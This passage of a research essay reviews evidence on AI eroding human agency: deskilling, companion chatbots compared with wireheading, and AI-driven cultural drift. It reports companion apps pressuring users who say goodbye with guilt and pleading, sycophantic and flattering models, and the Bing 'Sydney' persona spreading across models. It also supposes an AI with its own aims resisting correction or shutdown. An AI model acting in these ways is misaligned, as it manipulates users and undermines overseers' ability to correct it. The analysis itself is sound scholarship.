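A loss of agency can happen faster when someone intends it, because they can choose when to act and push everyone in the same direction. But an unintended change can also spread quickly if a company updates a product that millions of people use, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Deliberate steering also concentrates power, which is dangerous, but it gives people someone to sue or vote out if they still can. After an unintended loss, there may be nobody in control to remove. Replacing a company's managers wouldn't help much if the new ones faced the same incentives, so people would have to change what the systems are rewarded for. If an AI had its own aims, developers would have to correct it or shut it down, and it might resist.

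Blame depends on what people knew as well as what they wanted. The video service can fairly say that it didn't know about the breakups. But once an engineer discovers who is watching after midnight, a company that leaves the recommender running has chosen to keep the effect. The viewer's position is the same before and after that discovery, since he is still awake at three in the morning watching something he had meant to turn off.

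## Does relying on AI weaken people's own skill and judgment?

Even if nobody intends it, people who rely on AI could lose the abilities they need to manage without it or notice its mistakes. Researchers have measured three effects: people may accept wrong answers while using AI, perform worse once they no longer have it, or give up sooner when working alone. These effects are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. A student who copies a wrong answer from a chatbot may still be able to solve the problem herself, and a student who has forgotten how to solve it may still try hard.

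### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

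The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory. About a third worked on puzzles alone, and the others could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. They did not know that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a confident explanation.

People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to a chatbot solved 71% when its answer was right but only 32% when its answer was wrong. When they consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

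The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many of these people would have given the same wrong answer on their own. The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure. Participants consulted the chatbot on only about half of those puzzles, so the drop when they did consult it was probably nearer 27 points.

In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But they also did much better than the others when working without a chatbot, so wrong advice still left them 19 points below their unaided level, compared with 12 points for the others.

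Deferring to the chatbot was still reasonable. Even though it was wrong half the time, people with access to it in the first experiment solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, more than people working alone. If they had followed it at the same rates, they would have done as well as people working alone even with a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But people's accuracy then comes to depend on the system's, so anyone who controlled the chatbot could largely decide which puzzles they got wrong.

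None of this shows that people lost any skill. Participants spent one short session with the chatbot, and they could probably have solved the same puzzles alone just as well the next day as before the session.

### Performing worse without the tool

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

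Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to the tool pointing things out. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

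But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same months. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022. This let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might miss more adenomas whether or not they have used AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a critique by a Stanford gastroenterologist, points out that the time spent looking could matter a great deal and that other differences between the patients probably remained.

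There are two other reasons for caution. Detection fell most at the two centers where it had been highest, as would happen if their earlier three months had been unusually good by chance. When doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Something other than reliance on AI may have lowered detection overall, although doctors who had become less attentive might also have done worse with the tool.

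*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identified this as the only study with direct evidence of deskilling. Other colonoscopy studies have looked for a decline and found none. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

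| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed detectably after the doctors used AI. The study doesn't rule out a decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish decline, and two of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese center, also found no decline in detection without AI.

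The results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the tool. If so, the effect would be a lapse in attention rather than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, a few months of using AI probably didn't destroy skills built over decades.

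### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also stop trying. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. Some participants worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which gave a complete answer if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how they did.

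| | Participants analyzed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The first difference is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying. The second experiment fixed this flaw by testing everyone without AI at the start. The difference in problems solved shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping shrank to 3 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence that people give up sooner is therefore weaker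 than the evidence that they solve fewer problems.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13% when they later worked alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who had never had AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the answer-seekers may have been less motivated from the start, although they had done about as well as the others on the first test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Later skill was more closely linked to how much people reasoned for themselves while they had help than to how often they asked for it.

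Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do. But there are less worrying explanations. Participants who copied answers missed the practice that the others got, so part of the gap is skill they never gained rather than skill they lost. Some may have been annoyed at losing the assistant. Skipping a fraction problem also isn't a serious failing when solving it pays nothing. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

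Brain recordings don't settle the matter either. In *Your brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), which Zhou mentions, people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had lower neural engagement than people who wrote without AI. But the study had only 54 participants, and lower brain activity during a task shows only that people are doing less of the work, which is the purpose of the tool, not that they have become unable to do it.

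### When help improves skill

AI can be designed to guide people instead of giving them answers. Liu and colleagues describe a trial by Hamsa Bastani and others in which high school students who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide students prevented part of this harm. In a 2025 trial at Harvard by Greg Kestin and colleagues, physics students learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than from an active-learning class. However, that trial compared two ways of teaching, and most people who ask a chatbot for help are trying to finish a task rather than learn how to do it.

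Assistants for everyday work could borrow some of these methods. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they received feedback about that thinking. These methods would inconvenience users somewhat, and a company that trains its models to win users' immediate approval has little reason to adopt them.

### Feeling more capable

People who use AI every day often say it has given them more control over their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for Jigsaw, a unit of Google. In 2025 the participants recorded video diaries about their chatbot use, and the researchers interviewed each of them for about two hours at home or at work. The researchers also interviewed some participants' friends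 or relatives to see whether the accounts agreed.

People most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives. A father in Singapore had known nothing about support services for his autistic son, and now felt able to judge whether the clinicians were worth their fees. That would be a real gain in agency, because he could now check the experts he depended on.

A chatbot's mistakes rarely stop people from using it. A business owner whom Beacock and colleagues call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It assured her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she also credited it with helping her recognize spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. The researchers conclude that users weighed errors against how capable the chatbot made them feel, and that the feeling often mattered more.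 This fits Oberman's assumption that bad advice doesn't reduce reliance.

Many of the same people were worried. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was getting dumb. A woman who kept asking ChatGPT to revise her work emails had come to believe that it always wrote better than she could. Few participants felt any more able to influence government, the job market or AI itself, even when they felt much more in control of their own affairs.

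Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may be in confidence rather than skill, and that short-term gains could come at the expense of later ability. The puzzle experiments partly support this warning, because participants with a chatbot felt more confident even though half of its answers were wrong. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also cites experiments in which people scored higher on reasoning tasks with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done.

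The ethnography can't show how common either the gains or the illusions are, because the researchers deliberately recruited enthusiastic early users and so missed people who had tried chatbots and given up on them. But it does show what a survey might miss. Rhonda would say that AI had increased her agency, and that answer alone wouldn't reveal that she might be right about the cult but wrong about her business.

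### Which lost skills matter for agency

Forgetting how to navigate by the stars reduces a sailor's agency very little while GPS is reliable, but how GPS fails also matters. She will notice at once if the screen goes blank, but to suspect that it shows the wrong position, she needs some other way of knowing where she is.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, make a similar point about medicine. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, doctors practice that part less and can give more attention to the rest, such as deciding which growths matter. The letter calls this "skill reallocation" and considers it unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". It recommends regular practice with the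 AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. In a reply printed with the letter, members of the Polish team described their own study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. If a chatbot says that the ball costs 10 cents, anyone can work out that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the puzzle. A person could forget how to solve such puzzles and still catch the chatbot's mistakes. In colonoscopy the two skills are nearly the same, because a doctor can tell that the AI has missed a polyp only by seeing it herself. If she loses the ability to find polyps, she can't supervise the AI either.

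Not everyone needs to know how to check everything. Patients have never been able to find their own polyps, but they keep their agency as long as someone competent and answerable to them can. A society could let most people forget a skill if enough specialists kept it up.

Judging one's own interests is different, because no specialist can keep that skill on a person's behalf. One woman in the Jigsaw study credited AI with helping her leave an unfaithful boyfriend. The advice may well have increased her agency by helping her see what she already wanted. But if she later found that she couldn't decide whom to live with until a chatbot told her, she would have lost some agency. A friend could check the chatbot's facts, but not whether she wanted the life it recommended.

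Persistence also matters more than most of the skills it supports. An adult who has forgotten how to divide fractions can relearn it in an afternoon, but only if she is willing to be bad at it for a while. Liu and colleagues are more concerned about children, who need arithmetic and reading to learn algebra or evaluate an argument later. Someone who never acquires these skills can't do the work herself when the tool is wrong, and may not know that she lacks them.

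The existing experiments mostly measure the less important skills, such as solving puzzles, working with fractions and detecting polyps. These tasks have right answers, so they are convenient to score. It is much harder to test whether people who consult AI about their marriages and careers become worse at knowing what they want, and the existing experiments don't measure this.

### What longer studies would need to show

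Surveys can't settle whether relying on AI weakens skill. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes a survey that questioned office workers twice and linked heavier AI use to dependence, and dependence to a sense of lost skill. But the survey measured what workers believed about their skills rather than their actual skills. People who are already struggling may also turn to AI more, which would produce the same pattern.

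A convincing study would randomly assign people to receive, for example, full answers from AI, only hints, or no AI help for months, and would test everyone without AI at the start and at intervals. It would need many participants to detect a decline, because *Brainrot* (2026) is probably right that skills fade gradually and only partially. It should also pay for correct answers in some of the tests. If performance recovers when people are paid, they had stopped trying but could still do the work.

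Researchers should then retest the same people some weeks after they stop using AI. A quick recovery would point to a lapse in attention, as may have happened in Poland. If people needed retraining, they had lost a skill. Researchers could also plant errors to see whether people still catch bad advice, and record how people spend the time AI saves them to see whether they gain other abilities in exchange.

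Researchers could test people's judgment about their own interests by asking them to write down their priorities before a real decision, such as choosing a job, and then giving them advice that subtly conflicts with those priorities. The researchers would have to reveal the conflict before anyone signed a contract. If long-term AI users noticed the conflict less often than people who had been deciding for themselves, and the gap remained weeks after they stopped using AI, that would be much stronger evidence of lost agency than a drop in fraction scores. If both groups noticed it equally often, a decline in the users' skill at tasks they had delegated would look more like an ordinary division of labor.

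## Do AI companions and entertainment work like wireheading?

A person can keep all her skills and still stop using them for anything she once cared about. An AI companion would work like wireheading if it satisfied her want for company so easily that she stopped seeing her friends. Entertainment would do the same if made-up adventures led her to give up real ones. The resemblance would be closer still if she kept going back after her enjoyment had faded, since people can want things they no longer enjoy. Heavy use alone doesn't show any of this, because someone who chats with a companion every evening may still go to choir practice and keep up everything else she cared about.

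### Wanting more while liking less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wanting separates from liking. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal.

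In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. But people with warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness rose in every group during the month, slightly faster with the warm versions.

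This only mildly resembles wanting without liking. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, and people can be sad to lose something without feeling compelled to use it. The trial also set how often people talked to the model, so it couldn't show whether they would have sought it out more and more.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own ratings changed over the month:

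| | Grew sadder when conversations ended | Didn't grow sadder |
|---|---|---|
| Came to like the model more | 45% | 14% |
| Came to like the model less | 23% | 18% |

The researchers see signs of dependency in the 23% of people who came to like the model less but grew sadder about leaving it. However, sadness grew more often among people who came to like the model more (77%) than among those who came to like it less (56%). Comparing the versions is more informative, because the researchers assigned them at random. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the dependency pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

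Using a warm version of the AI companion for four weeks made no detectable difference to people's emotional health, loneliness or social ties. If the companions were replacing friends, the effect was too small or too slow to show up in this trial.

### Do people see less of each other?

An earlier trial by MIT and OpenAI can't show that chatbots make people lonely, though it is often cited as evidence that they do. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without AI, so the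 time of year could explain both changes.

Heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, and those having a bad month may have chatted more. The randomized comparisons gave mixed results. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time chatting, although this advantage disappeared with heavy use.

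A trial that took AI away provides better evidence. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the main assistants in their browsers. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations). Their mood didn't detectably change. Two weeks after the trial, they were still less lonely and also reported feeling more competent and autonomous.

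These effects are small and could be partly due to expectations, since everyone knew whether they had given up AI. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26% compared with 14%). The result is still notable because hardly anyone was using ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Without it, some people asked their family for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. ChatGPT seems to have replaced some human contact because it was useful, which is closer to reliance than to wireheading.

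A chatbot could also make friends seem disappointing by comparison. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, who either discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot or were in a group without AI. Those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, one flattering conversation made people feel they had already talked the problem through, and expect that being understood by a friend or relative would take more effort. This might eventually lead people to withdraw from others, but three weeks is too short to tell.

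UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting a student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot improved students' mood, but only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. They were also the most likely to keep up the habit afterward.

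### Why lonely users don't prove that AI causes loneliness

Companion use is already common, especially among the young. In 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital interviewed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that 33% had used AI for company, rising to 50% among daily AI users. About 93% had a close friend they saw in person, so most of those who used AI for company must have had one too. The survey used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries, so the percentages are approximate.

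Estimates also depend on what counts as a companion. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK had interacted with an AI companion. In Kirk and colleagues' sample of UK adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI for company had about 70% higher odds of being very lonely, even after adjusting for other factors, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* The researchers warn that this doesn't show what causes what. A student who moves to a new city, knows nobody and downloads a companion app adds to this link, even though he was lonely before he had the app. Illness could also isolate people and give them more time to chat.

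Following the same people over time only partly clarifies whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling disconnected. The researchers call their analysis exploratory.

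*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. But the researchers measured time spent with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether people started using the app before they became isolated.

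### How it compares with addiction

*Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of companion users, looks for six signs of behavioral addiction: the companion dominates a person's life, she uses it to manage her emotions, she needs more and more of it, she is anxious without it, it harms her relationships or work, and she tries to quit and fails.

Some people clearly have these problems. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quotes a teenager who wrote, "I try to quit, but I feel empty." Others described using Character.AI more and more, or feeling anxious without it. Their accounts resemble the struggle Portenoy's patient had with her stimulator. But people who are coping well have little reason to post, so we can't tell from these accounts how common the problem is. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*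 (2026), which also draws on forum posts, describes cases as relatively rare.

Tolerance to AI companions works differently from tolerance to drugs. When a drug user's usual dose stops working, they can take more. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions of the AI lost some of their appeal, but making them warmer would not have restored it, because people liked the warmest version less than a moderately warm one.

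Most users also seem able to stop. Zhao and colleagues asked 306 people to give up AI for two weeks, and at least 214 (70%) did so completely. However, they were earning an $80 bonus and had said in advance that they would stop for $40 a week, a condition that would have excluded anyone who couldn't bear to stop. In Zhang and colleagues' follow-up, 108 of the 439 people had quit within about a year. Neither study shows how many people tried to stop and failed.

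Literal brain stimulation is far more powerful than a chatbot. Olds's rats would press their pedal for hours. Fang and colleagues asked their participants to chat for at least five minutes a day, and the participants averaged 5.3 minutes. An electrode acts on the brain directly, whereas a chatbot has to hold someone's interest through conversation, which can become boring.

Ordinary entertainment may be more habit-forming than AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

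Short videos, which recommendation software selects for each viewer, are a better candidate for easy substitution. In the Gallup survey, 72% of young people with regular internet access often scrolled through them, and six in ten regularly did so when they felt lonely. According to Pplware, those who did rated scrolling as just as helpful as spending time with someone in person. The survey doesn't show that they scroll instead of calling a friend, which would be worrying. Most of them probably have times, such as two in the morning, when nobody is available.

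### When there is nobody else to talk to

Defenders reply that companions fill gaps that nobody else was filling. A housebound widower with no visitors doesn't give up any friendships by talking to a chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) supports them with evidence that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools could fight the loneliness endemic* gives the average drop after 15 minutes as 20 points with a companion and 19 with a person. The UBC students' loneliness didn't fall, but the researchers measured it after two weeks rather than right after a chat, so the relief may not last.

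Companions can also be easier to approach than professionals. The Express Tribune reported in 2026 on a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries. In the survey, 51% said it was easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for psychologists and 68% for friends.

The defense is convincing for people whose isolation is unlikely to end. UBC's researchers, who found no benefit for students' loneliness, suggest that companions might still help isolated elderly people. The defense is weaker when the isolation is temporary. Loneliness in October might lead a student to join a club and have friends by Christmas, but he may never join if a companion makes the loneliness bearable. Evidence about the most isolated users is also discouraging. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026)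 reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions, though the companions may not be the cause.

A company that earns money from subscriptions or advertising has little reason to help the student leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. They had a language model chat briefly with each app and then say it was leaving, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded with guilt, pleading, teasing hints or other pressure in 37% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 59%. The sixth, a wellness app, never did, so the technology doesn't make this behavior unavoidable.

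Pressuring people to stay works, at least briefly. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average when their chatbot wished them a peaceful day, and for 98 seconds when it hinted that it had one more thing to say. Curiosity helped to explain why they stayed, but enjoyment didn't, so this is a small example of an app holding people's attention without pleasing them. De Freitas and colleagues also found that such tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, which gives a company that cares about future revenue some reason to avoid the crudest ones.

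### What would make companions more like wireheading

AI companions don't work like wireheading for most people who use them now. Their appeal fades, most users still have friends, and trials have found at most small effects on how much users see other people. The comparison fits much better for the minority who have dropped other pursuits and can't stop, but no study here shows how large that minority is. The trials also lasted weeks rather than years, and Kirk's and Fang's used models now far out of date.

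Better personalization could change this, although remembering the user may not be enough. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial noticed when the model remembered them, but memory made no detectable difference to how much they liked it. A more promising method for the company would be to find how much warmth suits each person and vary it before they get bored. Even without this, models have been getting warmer since 2023, moving toward the most attractive level. On a scale from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), appeal and attachment peaked at about 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

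More immersive companions could keep people engaged for longer. Fang and colleagues' participants spent about 40% more time with the expressive voice than with text. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which augmented reality, which adds digital images to a view of the real world, increased both the benefits to users' mental health and the damage to their offline relationships. A convincing virtual world would be closer to Nozick's experience machine, because it could offer adventure and admiration as well as conversation.

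The largest change might come from AI companions that are useful as well as enjoyable. At present, a woman who enjoys her AI companion may still call her brother because the boiler has broken, and end up talking to him for an hour. If they each had a companion that could diagnose the fault and book the repair, they would have one less reason to call each other.

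## Could culture stop being shaped by people?

Cultural change is the last of the four routes to a loss of agency. It could affect even people who avoid AI, because they still pick up words and opinions from people who use chatbots every day.

### Machine culture

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three processes through which culture changes. People come up with new ideas and practices (variation), learn them from one another (transmission), and adopt some more widely than others (selection). AI now contributes to all three. An image generator produces new pictures, a chatbot passes on knowledge, and a recommendation system selects which video someone sees next.

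Their best example is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with moves that human players rarely made. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950 but rose suddenly after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also began making moves that neither the program nor earlier players had used, so a machine's influence can make people more inventive.

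*Machine culture* also points out that people select among AI systems by rating answers and abandoning products they dislike. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats this as a second evolutionary process. This selection gives people some influence over what AI contributes to culture, but it favors the systems people like, which aren't always the ones that benefit them.

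### The argument that culture could drift away from people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the same evolutionary view to argue that people could lose their influence over culture, as well as over the economy and the state. The cultural part of their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ideas and practices compete, and the ones that are best at spreading become common, whether or not they are good for people.
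2. Until now, they have needed people to hold them and pass them on.
3. This limited how harmful they could become, because ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear along with it.
4. AI can increasingly create, choose and transmit ideas without people.
5. The limit therefore weakens, and ideas could spread despite being very bad for people.

The Shakers, an American religious sect, illustrate the third step. They required celibacy, and although they had several thousand members in the nineteenth century, they have almost died out. An AI system that promoted a creed wouldn't need the creed's followers to have children, or even to survive.

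Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, from a different company, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. So a pattern can pass from one model to another through public text. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney funny or alarming, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress the character.

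Another claim is that AI could speed up cultural change, which would be dangerous even if people still chose what they liked. A political group could test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory in a weekend and keep the one that spread best. Kulveit and colleagues fear that societies wouldn't have time to develop defences, as they slowly did against spam email. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments offer limited support. Selecting the most persuasive replies made a small model considerably more persuasive but hardly improved the commercial ones, which suggests that such searches can have diminishing returns.

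Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work and reach wider audiences, while their cultures have little influence within the states they live in. People might likewise have more songs and stories than ever, but AI systems would make and select most of them. Kulveit and colleagues say this isn't obviously bad in itself, but it would leave people less able to correct a harmful trend. In absolute disempowerment, people no longer benefit from culture, either because they can't follow it any more or because it harms them, with AI systems using them as a resource in ideological battles they barely understand.

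The comparison with Indigenous peoples describes a possible result better than the cause. Governments took Indigenous peoples' land and sent their children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people become marginal without anyone taking such actions against them.

### Did depending on people keep culture safe?

*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) rejects the first premise in its strict Darwinian form, arguing that people rework ideas as they think about them and combine them with ideas from unrelated parts of life, rather than passing them on in fixed packages. The argument about AI can still hold, because it needs only the weaker claim that ideas sometimes spread for reasons other than being good for people. But if people rework the ideas they receive, they can also greatly change a story written by a machine.

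Kulveit and colleagues accept that the limit on harm was also loose. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, crippling many of them, and their communities survived. Culture's dependence on human hosts therefore did more to keep communities from collapsing than to protect people from harm. Reformers' campaigns helped end footbinding, which suggests that preserving people's ability to object and be heard may matter more than preserving the limit in the third premise.

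### How much of the web do machines write?

The fourth premise is the easiest to test, at least for writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on 5.1 million webpages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the software's errors. They estimate that by August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

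These figures count pages rather than readers, so a roofer's list of services tidied up by AI counts as much as an AI-written essay on how to live. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, a group that includes hair salons and roofing contractors, but on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most connected ones. Little-connected sites account for nearly four fifths of the growth since the end of 2021.

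Researchers also use AI to write. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites estimates that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 were processed with a language model, and that 22% of the content in computer science papers was AI-modified by September of that year.

### Do people pick up AI's words?

Speech gives better evidence of influence than writing, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since extended to April 2026) analyzed 737,083 hours of mostly spontaneous talk from podcasts. It tracked words that ChatGPT favored, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase". To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, it combined other words that had followed the same trend before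 ChatGPT's release.

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than expected (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was smaller in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports. The increase then reversed, and by the end of the study "delve" was 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts.

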